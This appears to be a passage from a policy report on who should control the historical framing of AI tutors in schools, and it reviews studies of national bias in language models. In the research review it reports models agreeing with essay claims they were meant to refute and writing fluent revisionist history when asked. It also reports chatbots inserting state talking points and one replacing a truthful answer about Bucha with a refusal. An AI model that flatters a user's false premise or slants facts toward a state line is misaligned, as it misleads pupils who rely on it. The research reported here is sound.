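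All of this assumes that a government can be trusted to teach history honestly, and some can't. The officials who put one wartime account into every Russian school in 2023 would have used control over a tutor to do the same. Farida Shaheed, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on cultural rights, defines revisionism in *Cultural rights* (2013) as politically organised changes to the image of the past that are "impervious to evidence", and notes that states often back up a single interpretation by banning or marginalising the others. In such a country, a foreign model might be the only place where a pupil could read about a famine or a massacre that the school leaves out, and national control would let the government block it.

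Gutmann's ideal includes two limits, nonrepression and nondiscrimination, and the first provides a reply to this objection. Nonrepression forbids a state, or any group within it, to use education to stifle reasoned discussion of competing ideas, so a government that suppresses an account loses its democratic claim to decide. This limit is easier to defend in theory than to apply in a contract negotiation, because somebody has to judge which governments have violated it. The most likely judges are the foreign company and its home government, which the democratic argument was supposed to exclude. It is also unclear how the limit would apply to a freely elected government that silences nobody but gives a minority's deportation two lines in the syllabus.

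How much pupils would lose depends on what other sources they can use. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, points out that people in countries with strict censorship may turn to unrestricted open-source chatbots that run on their own devices. Where pupils can do that, control over the default tutor matters less, whether the ministry is partisan or honest.

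### One common factual standard

If not every government can be trusted to adapt a tutor's account of the past, one solution is to let none of them change the facts. OpenAI adopted a version of this in its localisation policy, published in February 2026 in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*. The policy is based on the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave.

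Under the policy, localisation may change the language or tone of ChatGPT's answers, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a country's law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the company must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. It must also identify in the answer anything it adds for a particular country.

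If this worked as written, pupils on both sides of a border would get the same facts about the war between their countries, which national textbooks rarely give them. A minority would have some protection from a hostile ministry. The rule on omissions may be the most useful part for a history lesson. A textbook that leaves out a massacre usually shows no sign of the omission, but a pupil who is told that the law required the tutor to leave something out knows there is something to look for.

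OpenAI also makes a practical argument. Only a few countries can develop the most capable models themselves, so most will adapt someone else's. The supplier then has to set limits on what they may adapt, at least until somebody else does.

It is less clear how far the policy covers school tutors. The commitments on facts and omissions apply where OpenAI provides a product "directly to consumers", as it does with ChatGPT. OpenAI cites its Estonian school pilot, which uses local curricula and teaching methods, as an example of localisation, but does not say whether a tutor provided through a state programme counts as a consumer product. The applications that Singapore's education ministry builds with OpenAI's support seem even less likely to count. A separate set of red lines covers every deployment and rules out uses such as persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation and eroding participation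 in civic life. A slanted lesson on a border war would have to be extreme to cross any of these lines.

A difficult case for the policy arose on the day it appeared. Albergotti reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, on a version of ChatGPT fine-tuned for the government of the United Arab Emirates. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The details were still under negotiation, so this hope doesn't show what OpenAI agreed to. The version was for government use, and ordinary ChatGPT would remain available in the country, with notices where Emirati law blocks an answer. But if OpenAI supplied a model with an official political line, the policy's rule on facts would either not apply to government versions or be too weak to prevent one. The UAE also belongs to OpenAI's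 education programme, so this could eventually affect pupils.

However well a policy is written, people still have to judge the right balance of facts, and at present those people work for an American company. OpenAI has not presented itself as neutral between states. When OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, its programme for foreign governments, it described the products as "democratic AI rails" and promised to work "in coordination with the US government". Partner countries would also invest in "continued US-led AI leadership". This may make no difference for many subjects, but a Salvadoran pupil who asks about American support for the army during the civil war would depend on an American company's sense of balance, whichever American supplier the ministry chose.

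The policy also permits changes to language, and much of the disagreement is about wording. A supplier could classify replacing "invade" with "advance", the change at issue in the Japanese textbook dispute, as a change of either language or substance. The policy is no easier to apply to Dokdo. A standard that applied everywhere would presumably have a tutor tell pupils in Seoul and Tokyo alike that both countries claim the islets. That is true, but it is close to the wording that the Korean columnist considered a breach of the guidelines.

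Defenders of a common standard can answer that every standard reflects some point of view, and that a public standard for all customers is easier to check than dozens of private arrangements between a supplier and its client ministries. A company with customers on both sides of a border also has a commercial reason not to take sides, although that reason is weaker when its own government is a party to the dispute. The supplier could also leave the reference facts to a panel like the one behind the Franco-German textbook, at least where both governments wanted the panel to agree. In the 2025 announcement, OpenAI expressed interest in exploring "global democratic input" to shape AI but described no procedure for it.

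### Several accounts as the pupil's right

A different approach, drawn from human-rights law, is for the school to present competing accounts and teach pupils to judge between them. In Europe, its legal basis is Article 2 of Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees the right to education and requires the state to respect parents' religious and philosophical convictions.

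In *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v. Denmark* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Danish parents who had objected to compulsory sex education, and it set out how far a state may go in its teaching. The state decides what is on the curriculum, and parents can't have a subject removed because it touches on religion or philosophy. But the state must take care that schools convey information in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner", and it may not pursue an aim of indoctrination that disregards parents' convictions. The Court restated this test in *Folgerø and Others v. Norway* (2007).

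In *Folgerø*, humanist parents in Norway objected to a compulsory subject that combined Christianity with other religions and philosophies. Their children could get only a partial exemption. The Court accepted that the subject could devote more time to Christianity than to other beliefs. It still found a violation, by nine votes to eight, because the teaching of Christianity also differed in kind from the teaching of other beliefs and the exemption was burdensome to use. Norway then changed the law to require objective, critical and pluralistic teaching. By analogy, a history tutor could spend more time on its own country's past than on its neighbours', as long as it didn't teach the national account as doctrine.

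The test covers every school subject, and the manner of teaching as well as the content, so a state-supplied tutor would seem to fall within it. But the right belongs to parents, and a "conviction" must reach "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". A father's objection that the tutor is too kind to a former president would probably count only as an opinion. The Court has also tolerated patriotic occasions. In *Valsamis v. Greece* (1996) it found no violation when a school suspended a Jehovah's Witness for staying away from a national-day parade.

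In her report to the UN General Assembly, Shaheed treats children's right to develop their own historical perspective as part of the right to education. She calls the approval of a single history textbook "problematic" because it gives one narrative a monopoly. A single default tutor is open to the same objection. She recommends that states approve many textbooks and set goals for history teaching without prescribing the conclusions, that historians write the books, and that teachers ideally have 30 per cent of their time for material that no ministry has approved.

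Much of the textbook manipulation Shaheed lists is framing, which could also occur in a tutor's answers. Her list includes selecting facts, choosing between terms such as "war of liberation" and "conquest", and using language so certain that it leaves no room for debate. A tutor that gives one fluent answer and moves on to the next exercise could easily use such language without anyone intending it.

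One of Shaheed's examples of good practice is a book by Palestinian and Israeli researchers who had concluded that a shared narrative was not achievable. Each page has three columns, one for the Palestinian account, one for the Israeli account and one left empty for the pupil's notes. Neither education ministry had approved the book when she wrote. At a Human Rights Council panel reported by UN Geneva (2014), Shaheed argued that plural accounts matter most in societies coming out of conflict, because they make victims visible. The book's lack of approval suggests that ministries in those societies are also the least willing to allow such accounts.

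None of this binds an AI company. The Court's judgments bind the states that have accepted the Convention and the protocol. Countries with AI programmes in schools that have accepted both include Estonia, Greece, Slovakia and Armenia, but not Kazakhstan, Jordan, Singapore, the UAE or El Salvador. Russia ceased to be a party in 2022. An Estonian parent who objected to the state's tutor could therefore take Estonia, but not OpenAI, to the Court after trying the Estonian courts. Shaheed's report is non-binding advice to states, but it draws on binding treaties such as the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified.

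A duty to present several accounts can protect people who deny atrocities. The Salvadoran military, for example, still maintains that the dead at El Mozote were guerrillas. A tutor told simply to give both sides would present that claim and the truth commission's findings as if the evidence were evenly split. This false balance helps deniers, who don't need to convince a pupil that the massacre never happened if the school's own tutor calls it a matter of debate. A foreign government could also invoke pluralism to demand space for its version of a war it started.

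The usual reply is that the Court asked for teaching that is objective and critical as well as pluralistic. Shaheed similarly distinguishes events, which can be proven, sometimes in a court of law, from narratives about them, which are partial. She would include a narrative only if it "rigorously follow[s] the highest deontological standards", meaning the professional ethics of historians. She cites a 2001 Council of Europe recommendation that counts denying or omitting historical facts as a misuse of history, and the UN Human Rights Committee's view that states should not punish people for mistaken opinions about the past. These positions are compatible because a retired colonel can be free to deny a massacre in a newspaper without a school having to teach his denial.

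Someone still has to decide which accounts are serious enough to include. Shaheed would leave this to commissions of historians from several countries or communities, preferably appointed by professional associations. Such a commission would have an easy task with El Mozote, but a much harder one with disputes in which each country's historians defend a different account with respectable evidence.

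### Learning first

On the last view, a slight slant in a handful of history answers seems acceptable if a foreign tutor teaches mathematics and reading much better than the alternatives. Most of pupils' questions are presumably about equations, essays and set texts, and only a few are about wars or borders. Pupils who can't read a page of history also gain nothing from its being balanced, which matters in a country with reading scores as low as El Salvador's.

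People rarely state the trade-off so bluntly. Kirkland (2026), in *Debates over AI Sovereignty could result in a painful lesson for students*, comes close by treating the push for sovereignty as a threat to pupils' access to learning tools. Justin Spelhaug, who runs Microsoft's work with schools, makes the positive case in Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* (2026). He concedes that casual use without a teacher's oversight can hold pupils back, but considers AI "a pretty valuable tool in many scenarios" when it helps them dig deeper into their materials. Ha offers some unexpected support by wanting to review whether South Korea's national model project can narrow the gap with the most capable models, which implies that a national tutor would be weaker for now.

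This argument depends on large gains in learning, and the evidence for them is thin. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford updated their review of research on AI in education and found strong evidence of cause and effect in only 52 of 1,686 papers, about 3 per cent. Their standard was demanding. Of the 868 papers added in the update, 201 described randomised trials or close substitutes, but only 32 passed.

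The 52 papers also cover the wrong subjects and settings for this purpose. The new studies mostly measured outcomes in science and computer science, less often in mathematics or literacy, and most took place in colleges and universities. Only five of the new studies of tools for students came from American schools.

In these studies, AI helped more often when students used it to understand new material than when they had it do the work, but neither use helped consistently. A study of an online mathematics platform illustrates the risk of having AI do the work. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on practice problems that they could easily type into a chatbot than on problems built around graphs. They then did worse on the easily typed problems in supervised tests. In some other studies, students who learned with AI were still ahead three days to a week later, but nobody has yet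 shown gains that last much longer.

AI tools built for education did not always beat general-purpose chatbots, so a state that adapts ChatGPT into a tutor is not guaranteed a better teacher. In one study, a chatbot that supported teachers lowered achievement among the students of weaker teachers, which is relevant to countries that give the tool to teachers first, as Kazakhstan does. *AI is in nearly every classroom* cites a similar warning from the OECD's *Digital Education Outlook* for 2026, which found that students often produce better work with AI, but that the gains often disappear, and sometimes reverse, when they lose access to it.

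Teachers' unions have focused instead on what the companies gain. The American Federation of Teachers, the second-largest teachers' union in the United States, drew up contract terms that Microsoft accepted in September 2026 and Anthropic later adopted. As Keierleber describes them, the terms ban the use of pupils' data to train models, prohibit chatbots designed to foster emotional attachment, and let schools end the contract and seek damages if a company breaks them. By negotiating such terms, the union accepts AI in schools, whereas some parents want to keep it out. One New York campaigner called the terms "a giant nothingburger". In the same month that Microsoft accepted them, New York City and Los Angeles restricted pupils' use of AI. None of the terms Keierleber lists concerns the accuracy or balance of what a tutor teaches.

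A harsher criticism appeared on the website of Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions. In *Are AI Frameworks complicit in turning schools into AI testing grounds* (2026), the researchers Susan Robertson and Michele Martini examine the AI literacy frameworks that UNESCO, the OECD and the European Commission promote to school systems, and ask whether they protect pupils or mainly encourage more use of AI, which gives companies more data. The OECD and Commission framework will feed into a test of media and AI literacy in PISA 2029, so countries that care about their PISA results will have a reason to follow it. The description of schools as testing grounds is partly accurate, because there are so few good studies that any country giving a tutor to a whole year group is running an experiment. Estonia is unusual in having attached a randomised trial to its rollout.

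Defenders of the learning-first view can fairly answer that limited evidence does not prove there is no effect. The Stanford review stops at June 2026, so it covers older models than pupils would use now, and newer ones may teach better. A ministry could also keep the tutor for subjects where it seems to help and switch it off for contested history. On the learning-first view, pupils would lose very little. But this would not keep the tutor out of contested history entirely, because a reading comprehension passage on national independence can frame events as much as a history lesson can.

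### Where the disagreement is about facts

Some of this disagreement is about values, and no experiment will settle whether consent matters more than accuracy. But much of it depends on questions researchers can answer, starting with whether models' accounts of history reflect national framings at all. If American and Chinese models describe the same war in much the same way, Ha's case for a Korean model is much weaker, though Gutmann's argument about consent is unaffected. If they differ sharply, "a slight slant" is the wrong description, and defenders of the learning-first view have to justify accepting a larger one.

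The source of a tutor's slant also matters. A ministry can rewrite a system prompt, but that may not help much if the slant comes from the model's training text. National control might then require a national model, which would cost far more. If the slant comes from fine-tuning, the supplier could correct it for every country at once, as a common standard would require. If the slant changes with the language of the question, pupils in a bilingual country could get two different accounts from the same tutor.

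A tutor's framing may also have little effect on pupils. They forget much of what they read, and they learn about the past from parents, films and teachers too. Proof that framing hardly changes what pupils believe would support the learning-first view more than any other finding would, and the opposite finding would strengthen the other three views.

Finally, each remedy has to work in practice. National control needs retraining or local instructions that remove a foreign framing without replacing it with a cruder one. OpenAI's rule needs a way to measure the "balance of facts", or nobody can tell when a localised model has broken the rule. A right to several accounts is of little use unless a tutor can set out the serious ones fairly, in the pupil's language, without inventing a second side to the El Mozote massacre.

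## What tests of AI models on contested history have found

Researchers have been testing AI models on disputed events and borders since at least 2023. They ask a model a question, repeat it in another language or to another model, and measure how the answers differ. Models favour some countries' accounts over others, but how strongly depends heavily on the form of the question. The country where a model was developed predicts its answers less well than one might expect.

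### Choosing between two countries' accounts

In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) tested models for national framing by showing them two countries' accounts of an event and asking which was right. They used 109 events from 55 conflicts. Each event involved two of four countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China. For each event, the team prepared a short neutral description and an account from each side. The model could pick either account, call both equally correct, or call both incorrect or misleading.

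The Greek Civil War of 1946–49 is one of the events. In the neutral description, the Greek government defeated the army of the country's Communist Party. In the American account, crucial US support for the government defended Greek democracy and helped the country resist communism. In the Soviet account, a popular movement was seeking independence, and Western support for the government was undue intervention in Greek affairs. In both accounts, outsiders helped the government. They differ on whether this help protected Greece or interfered in it, which is mostly a matter of framing.

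Four models were each tested three times on every event. The table shows their answers, in per cent, on the 14 events between the United States and China.

| Model | American account | Chinese account | Both equally correct | Both incorrect or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI, US) | 81 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta, US) | 29 | 24 | 43 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba, China) | 31 | 21 | 38 | 10 |
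| GigaChat-Max (Sber, Russia) | 71 | 14 | 14 | 0 |

GPT-4o-mini chose the American account four times out of five, and nearly as often against the Soviet Union. Llama, also American, more often called both accounts equally correct. The Chinese model chose the American account slightly more often than the Chinese one. In English, the Russian model GigaChat-Max chose the Soviet account less often than the opposing one against all three other countries. Against the United States, it chose the Soviet account 28 per cent of the time and the American one 64 per cent. So people who want a home-built model, like Ha in South Korea, can't assume that it will give the nation's own account.

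The team then added a request for an unbiased answer, free of stereotypes, to the instructions. This barely changed the results. GPT-4o-mini, for example, favoured the American account in 83 per cent of cases, up from 81. When told to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four models favoured the Chinese account in about 93 per cent of cases or more. An education ministry can write either instruction into a tutor's system prompt. On this evidence, it could easily give a tutor a national slant, but would not remove one with a general request for fairness.

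Two more versions of the test labelled each account with a country's name. When the labels were correct, GPT-4o-mini chose the American account over the British one 91 per cent of the time, up from 76, while Qwen2.5 rated the two equally correct 73 per cent of the time, up from 9. When the labels were swapped, so that the American account appeared as China's and vice versa, Llama rated both accounts incorrect or misleading 76 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5 did so 67 per cent of the time. This was arguably the right answer, since a mislabelled account is misleading, though Salnikov and colleagues suggest that the swap may have confused the models.

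Part of the slant may come from how the accounts are written. In the Greek example, the American account is stated as fact, while the Soviet account is hedged as what the Soviet Union "viewed" as intervention. A model that favors confident prose would choose the American account for its style alone. Grok, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini drafted some of the accounts and descriptions, which the team then revised. Smaller countries appear mainly as places where large ones compete. The set includes the Salvadoran civil war, for example, but no Salvadoran account of it, and the team acknowledges the same gap for the Korean War.

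The paper's authors all work at Russian institutions, one of them at Sber AI, part of the group that makes GigaChat. They might have had an interest in showing that American models favour America, but they found much the same slant in GigaChat.

### The same question in another language

A query-language effect is a difference in the substance of a model's answer caused by the language of the question. Bryan Li, Samar Haider and Chris Callison-Burch built an early test for it, called BorderLines, by asking models about each of a set of disputed territories in several languages and comparing the answers. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023), which appeared at a conference in 2024, reported that models recalled different information in different languages and that larger models tended to do worse. Those models are now several generations old, so the finding about size may no longer hold.

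In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, Kim and Kim (2025) tested five models, including one each from Korea, China and Japan. They asked 70 factual questions, along with questions on four disputes between the three countries, in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English. One of the disputes was over Dokdo, the islets behind the South Korean textbook argument. On the factual questions, answers tended to follow the language of the question. On the disputes, Kim and Kim found that both the language and the model's training affected the answers, so a ministry that switched to a national model would address only the effect of training.

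In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) gave 13 models 14 statements in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. The models first answered yes or no, then rated their agreement from 1 to 10, then wrote a short essay. For each statement, the researchers scored how well the answers in each language agreed with the consensus across all models and languages. A score of 1 meant full agreement.

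Agreement was nearly perfect on whether the wartime Antonescu regime was responsible for the crimes of the Holocaust in Romania. It was much lower on statements that matter to national identity. In Hungarian, the score was only 0.38 for the statement that Transylvania, which passed from Hungary to Romania after the First World War, was predominantly Romanian in 1918. Censuses can largely answer that question, although the answer depends a little on what "predominantly" means. In Russian, the score was 0.31 on whether a Roman population and its language survived in the region after the empire withdrew, and 0.15 on whether the communist dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu's early contributions to public welfare were "irrefutable".

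Those scores call for some caution. The consensus is that of 13 AI models, not of historians, so a low score shows a difference from the other models rather than an error. A model's yes or no could easily depend on how the translator rendered "irrefutable". Even within a single language, models gave the same yes or no across four identical runs in only 75 to 81 per cent of cases, so some of the difference between languages is probably noise. Cocu and colleagues work in Bucharest and chose Hungarian as the counter-narrative to a Romanian baseline, though they also had a professional medievalist check the statements.

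Salnikov's team tested for the same effect by translating their prompts into Russian, French and Chinese with Google Translate, and reported only marginal differences. That slightly understates the difference for GPT-4o-mini, which chose the American account for 11 of the 14 American-Chinese events when prompted in English and for 8 when prompted in Chinese. However, 14 events are too few to settle whether the language had an effect.

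*Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) reports a much larger test that suggests why the results differ. The researchers asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in 12 languages and collected 75,896 usable answers. The models named Alexander Popov, whom Russia credits with the radio, in 85 per cent of answers to questions in Russian and 48 per cent in other languages. They named Alberto Santos-Dumont, Brazil's candidate for the aeroplane, in 81 per cent of answers to questions in Portuguese and 66 per cent in other languages. The models almost always named the Wright brothers and Alexander Graham Bell, whatever the language.

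Some questions were open, such as who invented the radio, and others named two candidates. Models presented a single inventor as settled fact, without mentioning a rival, in 11 per cent of answers to open questions and 3 per cent of answers to questions that named two candidates. The language effect was also stronger with open questions. Asking an open question in the language associated with a candidate roughly tripled the odds that a model would name that person, while across both kinds of question the odds rose by about 80 per cent.

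Salnikov's prompts always contained both accounts, so the models never had to recall either one, and the language of the question had less opportunity to affect their answers. A pupil's question usually contains neither account, so the larger language effects are the better guide to what a pupil would see, although Guey and colleagues acknowledge that inventions are a mild subject. Most of Guey's team works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but their result did not change when they left out the one dispute in which a main candidate for the invention was Chinese.

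### American and Chinese models

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, let four models write freely about political issues. They drew 60 issues from American and Chinese news reports, half about each country, and combined each with 100 realistic writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or the outline of a report. Using three wordings of each issue and two languages produced 36,000 prompts per model. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each text as favourable, neutral or critical. The researchers had first compared its judgements with human ones on 500 texts.

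The table adds up their results for the issues about China. The remaining texts were neutral or refusals.

| Model | Favourable, English (%) | Critical, English (%) | Favourable, Chinese (%) | Critical, Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 11 | 33 | 31 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | 12 | 40 | 22 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 16 | 34 | 38 | 15 |
| Qwen3 (China) | 13 | 27 | 39 | 11 |

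In English, DeepSeek criticised China about as often as GPT-4o-mini did. Both were far more favourable to China when writing in Chinese. Across all 60 issues, changing the language affected the answers slightly more than changing from American to Chinese models did. On some issues about the United States, such as American influence in Latin America, the model's country of origin mattered more than the language. These tests did not include Spanish, but if the same pattern holds there, what a Salvadoran pupil is told about Washington's role in the civil war would depend considerably on which supplier the ministry had chosen.

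These were current issues rather than history lessons, though they included Tibet, Taiwan and Hong Kong, where the disputes are partly about history. Lim and Röttger note that their labels don't capture framing within a text, and that they can't tell which feature of a Chinese or American model causes the difference. They work at universities in Britain and Italy and have no obvious stake in the result.

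The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service, whose job is to warn the public about foreign threats, asked DeepSeek about Estonia's security and the war in Ukraine. It describes the results in *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, part of its 2026 report. About 80 per cent of one answer on Russia's attack consisted of China's official talking points, although the question had not mentioned China. On Bucha, the Ukrainian town where Russian troops killed civilians in 2022, DeepSeek described international concern and investigations, then praised China's support for peace. It declined to answer when asked directly whether Russia had committed crimes there.

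The finding most relevant to schools is that DeepSeek's answers were more neutral the older the event. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service describes DeepSeek's accounts of Estonia's return to independence in 1991, and of the unrest in Tallinn in 2007 over a Soviet war memorial, as relatively neutral. These are the only two older events the Service mentions, and neither is the annexation of 1940. The pattern may therefore not hold generally. The Service did not publish its questions, the number of attempts or the version of DeepSeek, so nobody can repeat the test or check whether the quoted answers were typical.

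A later study with a stated sample gives the finding some support. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), published by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, started from the Estonian report. Its author asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, first in English and then in Mandarin, to see how often the models replaced an answer about, say, Australia with official statements about China. Such replacements would be a sign of information guidance, the Chinese authorities' steering of media content and AI output.

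In tests by CEIAS, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 inserted Chinese material into about one in three answers on sensitive topics such as human rights and political opposition, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in about one in four. On the ten most affected topics, the average share of answers with such material across the four models rose from 24 per cent in English to 59 per cent in Mandarin, although Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 hardly changed. All four models answered questions about history and education without inserting it, except where the country was Taiwan. But CEIAS scored only insertions, so an answer about the Korean War could omit much of the history and still pass. CEIAS also asked each model each question only once per language, and used Claude, an American competitor's model, to score the answers.

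In a piece published by CEPA, an American policy institute, the researcher Sarah Cook compares the Estonian report with two other European assessments. A Swedish-funded study found traces of Chinese guidance in models that other companies had built on Chinese ones. The other assessment tested chatbots from several countries on Ukraine.

### The war in Ukraine

Samokhodskyi (2026) ran this audit through his project, Policy Genome, and describes it in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*. He put seven questions about well-known Russian claims, in English, Ukrainian and Russian, to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Alice, from the Russian company Yandex. One question was whether Ukraine had staged the Bucha massacre.

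DeepSeek answered all seven questions accurately in both English and Ukrainian. In Russian, it used Kremlin terms in two of its seven answers (29 per cent), for example by calling the 2014 Maidan revolution a "coup". Alice endorsed Russian propaganda in six of its seven Russian answers (86 per cent) and refused to answer six of the same seven questions in English. Samokhodskyi also recorded a video of Alice giving a truthful answer about Bucha and then replacing it with a refusal. The contrast between Alice's results in Russian and English is too large to be chance, but DeepSeek's Russian result could be quite different with another seven questions.

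The four Western chatbots answered 86 to 95 per cent of the questions correctly and never fully endorsed propaganda. Their fault was false balance, which occurred in 5 to 19 per cent of cases. One replied that who provoked the conflict "depends on one's perspective". Samokhodskyi counts this as manufactured doubt, because courts and UN investigations have established that Russia was the aggressor. He is right about who invaded, but "provoked" is a looser word that can also refer to causes. A tutor could discuss causes as long as it also stated plainly who attacked whom.

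Samokhodskyi told Euronews (2026) that he wanted to find out whether and how AI systems lie about the war. The EU funded the work. He recommends that governments pay for continuous audits, and the project's method page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, offers custom audits to anyone who wants to know how AI describes their country. He therefore benefits if people take the problem seriously. Unlike the Estonian intelligence service, however, he has published his questions and method.

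In June 2026, the state-funded Institute of the Estonian Language released a larger test, which ranked 60 models by how well they avoid the positions that Russia promotes (Ars Technica, *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda*, 2026). The test had 75 questions in three languages. Anthropic's Claude models took the top places, followed by Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* The best model from Mistral, the French company that many Europeans see as their alternative to American suppliers, came 47th, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. A country that chose Mistral because it is European would therefore get a tutor that ranked lower on this test than Alibaba's Chinese model.

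The judge that scored the answers was itself a Claude model. AI judges are known to prefer their own writing, so Guey's team did not let judges score answers from their own models. Disinformation experts from Propastop, an Estonian group, validated the judge, which reduces this concern but does not remove it. The ranking also measures slant in only one direction, so a model that repeated Estonia's official position on every question could score very well.

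### Omission, and agreeing with the pupil

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tested five mid-sized models for revisionism, defined as distorting history for political or ideological ends. Its dataset, HistoricalMisinfo, contains 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, with a factual account and a documented revisionist account of each. The models wrote about every event in 11 formats, including a history textbook passage, a museum label and a social media post. Three other models then judged whether each text was closer to the factual or the revisionist account.

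When the requests were neutral, the share of texts that failed this check ranged from 11 per cent for Grok-3-mini to 32 per cent for Mistral-7B. Textbook passages were among the most factual formats, and social media posts and museum labels were among the least. Outright revisionism made up no more than about 4 per cent of the failures. For most models, the most common fault was leaving out or softening the worst facts, such as calling a state-organised famine "agricultural difficulties", a phrase that a pupil who doesn't already know about the famine has no reason to question.

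Some of the failures probably come from gaps in the model's knowledge. In the team's own example, the model had to write a museum label about a serious Soviet industrial accident in 1957, and the request did not name the place. The right answer was the explosion of a nuclear waste tank at Kyshtym, which the authorities hid for years. The model invented a dam failure, an error that favours no political side.

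When Ortu and colleagues then asked the models directly for the revisionist version, failure rates rose to between 81 and 97 per cent. They treat this as a serious weakness, but it is less clearly one in a classroom, where a teacher may want pupils to write a speech as a Soviet official would have given it. The danger is that a pupil who has heard the revisionist version at home will ask the tutor to explain why it is true and get a fluent explanation with no correction.

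In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the 2023 to 2025 history papers from the Matura, Poland's school-leaving exam. They marked the answers by the official scheme, and an experienced examiner checked the marks. The two best models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored over 96 per cent, while human candidates averaged 44 per cent. The other six all scored lower on Polish history than on world history, by up to 10.8 percentage points. Scores varied most on modern Polish history, including the communist period.

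Some essay questions made a claim that candidates were supposed to argue against. GPT-5.4 failed to do so in two thirds of its attempts, and most of the other models also tended to agree with the claim. Essays that argued the wrong way averaged 14.68 points out of 15, almost the same as the 14.69 for those that argued the right way. A ministry that checked a tutor by giving it the national exam could therefore see an excellent score and learn almost nothing about how the tutor frames history.

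Trzoss and colleagues also found that models often accepted a historical source's claims without questioning them. In one question, most of the models ordered several documents by comparing what they described, when they should have considered who wrote them and when. For contested history, this may matter more than a missing date, because a pupil who pastes in a wartime newspaper article needs help to see it as one side's account.

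### Weaknesses of the methods

Forced choice, where the model must pick one of the tester's options, makes results easy to count and compare, but it can rule out the best answer. Cocu's team forbade "it depends", which is often the answer a history teacher would want if it came with a good explanation. The same models sometimes answered yes to a statement and then gave it a low rating on a scale of 1 to 10, so neither response reliably shows what they would write for a pupil. Forced choice also can't show which facts a model would leave out, because the tester has already supplied them. It is a reasonable test of whether a model leans towards one side when pushed, but it doesn't predict a tutor's answers well.

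Free answers are closer to what pupils see, but researchers have to grade them, and for tens of thousands of texts they usually use another AI model. This works well for simple questions. In the inventions study, two AI graders agreed 98 per cent of the time on whether an answer had named a particular person, but 79 per cent of the time on whether it treated the credit as settled, partly disputed or open. The three judges in the revisionism study gave the same score on a four-point scale in only 59 per cent of cases. The graders are thus least reliable on tone and emphasis, which are a large part of framing. Five human raters who scored 30 of the same texts also agreed only moderately.

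A deeper difficulty is that every test needs a neutral account to measure against, and the tester supplies it. The Ukrainian news site Texty.org.ua and its partner OpenBabylon gave 27 open-weight models 2,803 questions, each with a pro-Ukrainian answer, a "Western neutrality" answer, a Russian propaganda answer and a dismissive one. In *What does AI think about Ukraine?*, they report that models chose the Russian answer most often on history, at 27 per cent. But they also class Western neutrality as a bias, and concede that the pro-Ukrainian answer is "not necessarily objective". On one question, the neutral option was that Ukrainian identity had faced serious challenges from internal divisions and outside pressure, a statement many historians would accept. The test is useful for measuring how far models depart from a Ukrainian perspective, which Ukrainians may reasonably want to know, but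 it has no option defined simply as the accurate answer.

No professional historian helped write the revisionism study's factual accounts, and most of its sources were in English or from Western scholarship. The study left out Turkey because its other cases already covered genocide denial, so Armenian officials, whose schools now have ChatGPT Edu, would probably find little in it about the dispute that matters most to them.

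Many of the models are also out of date. GPT-4o-mini, which produced the clearest pro-American result, dates from 2024, and the revisionism study used small or mid-sized models that are well behind the best ones. Newer models seem better at rejecting propaganda. Ars Technica reports that the best 2024 model on the Estonian ranking scored 73.1, which would put it in the bottom third of models released in 2026. But Google's recent Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 73, so a newer model is not necessarily better. The query-language effect has also persisted, since ten of the eleven models in the inventions study were much newer than GPT-4o-mini.

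The largest gap is that nobody has published a test of a school tutor as pupils use it. Nearly all these researchers sent questions to a general model with no system prompt, no approved textbook to retrieve from and no age filter. The patriot experiment suggests that such additions could affect answers more than the underlying model does, because two short sentences of instructions overturned GPT-4o-mini's preference for the American account. AI Leap continuously tests its Estonian app, but those tests seem to concern how the app teaches, not how it describes the past.

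Estonia's app also differs from the tested models in that, outside language lessons, it replies only in Estonian, even if a pupil writes in Russian. In the inventions study, the models answered in the language of the question 99 per cent of the time, so the researchers could not tell whether the language of the question or that of the answer caused the effect. If the answer's language causes it, the Estonian rule may already give pupils who write in Russian the same account of 1940 as everyone else. If the cause is the question's language, those pupils would still get a different account, but the difference would be harder to see because every answer is in Estonian. Guey's team says the most informative next step is an experiment that fixes the language of the answer and varies that of the question. AI Leap could run one on its own app.

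## How national framings get into a model

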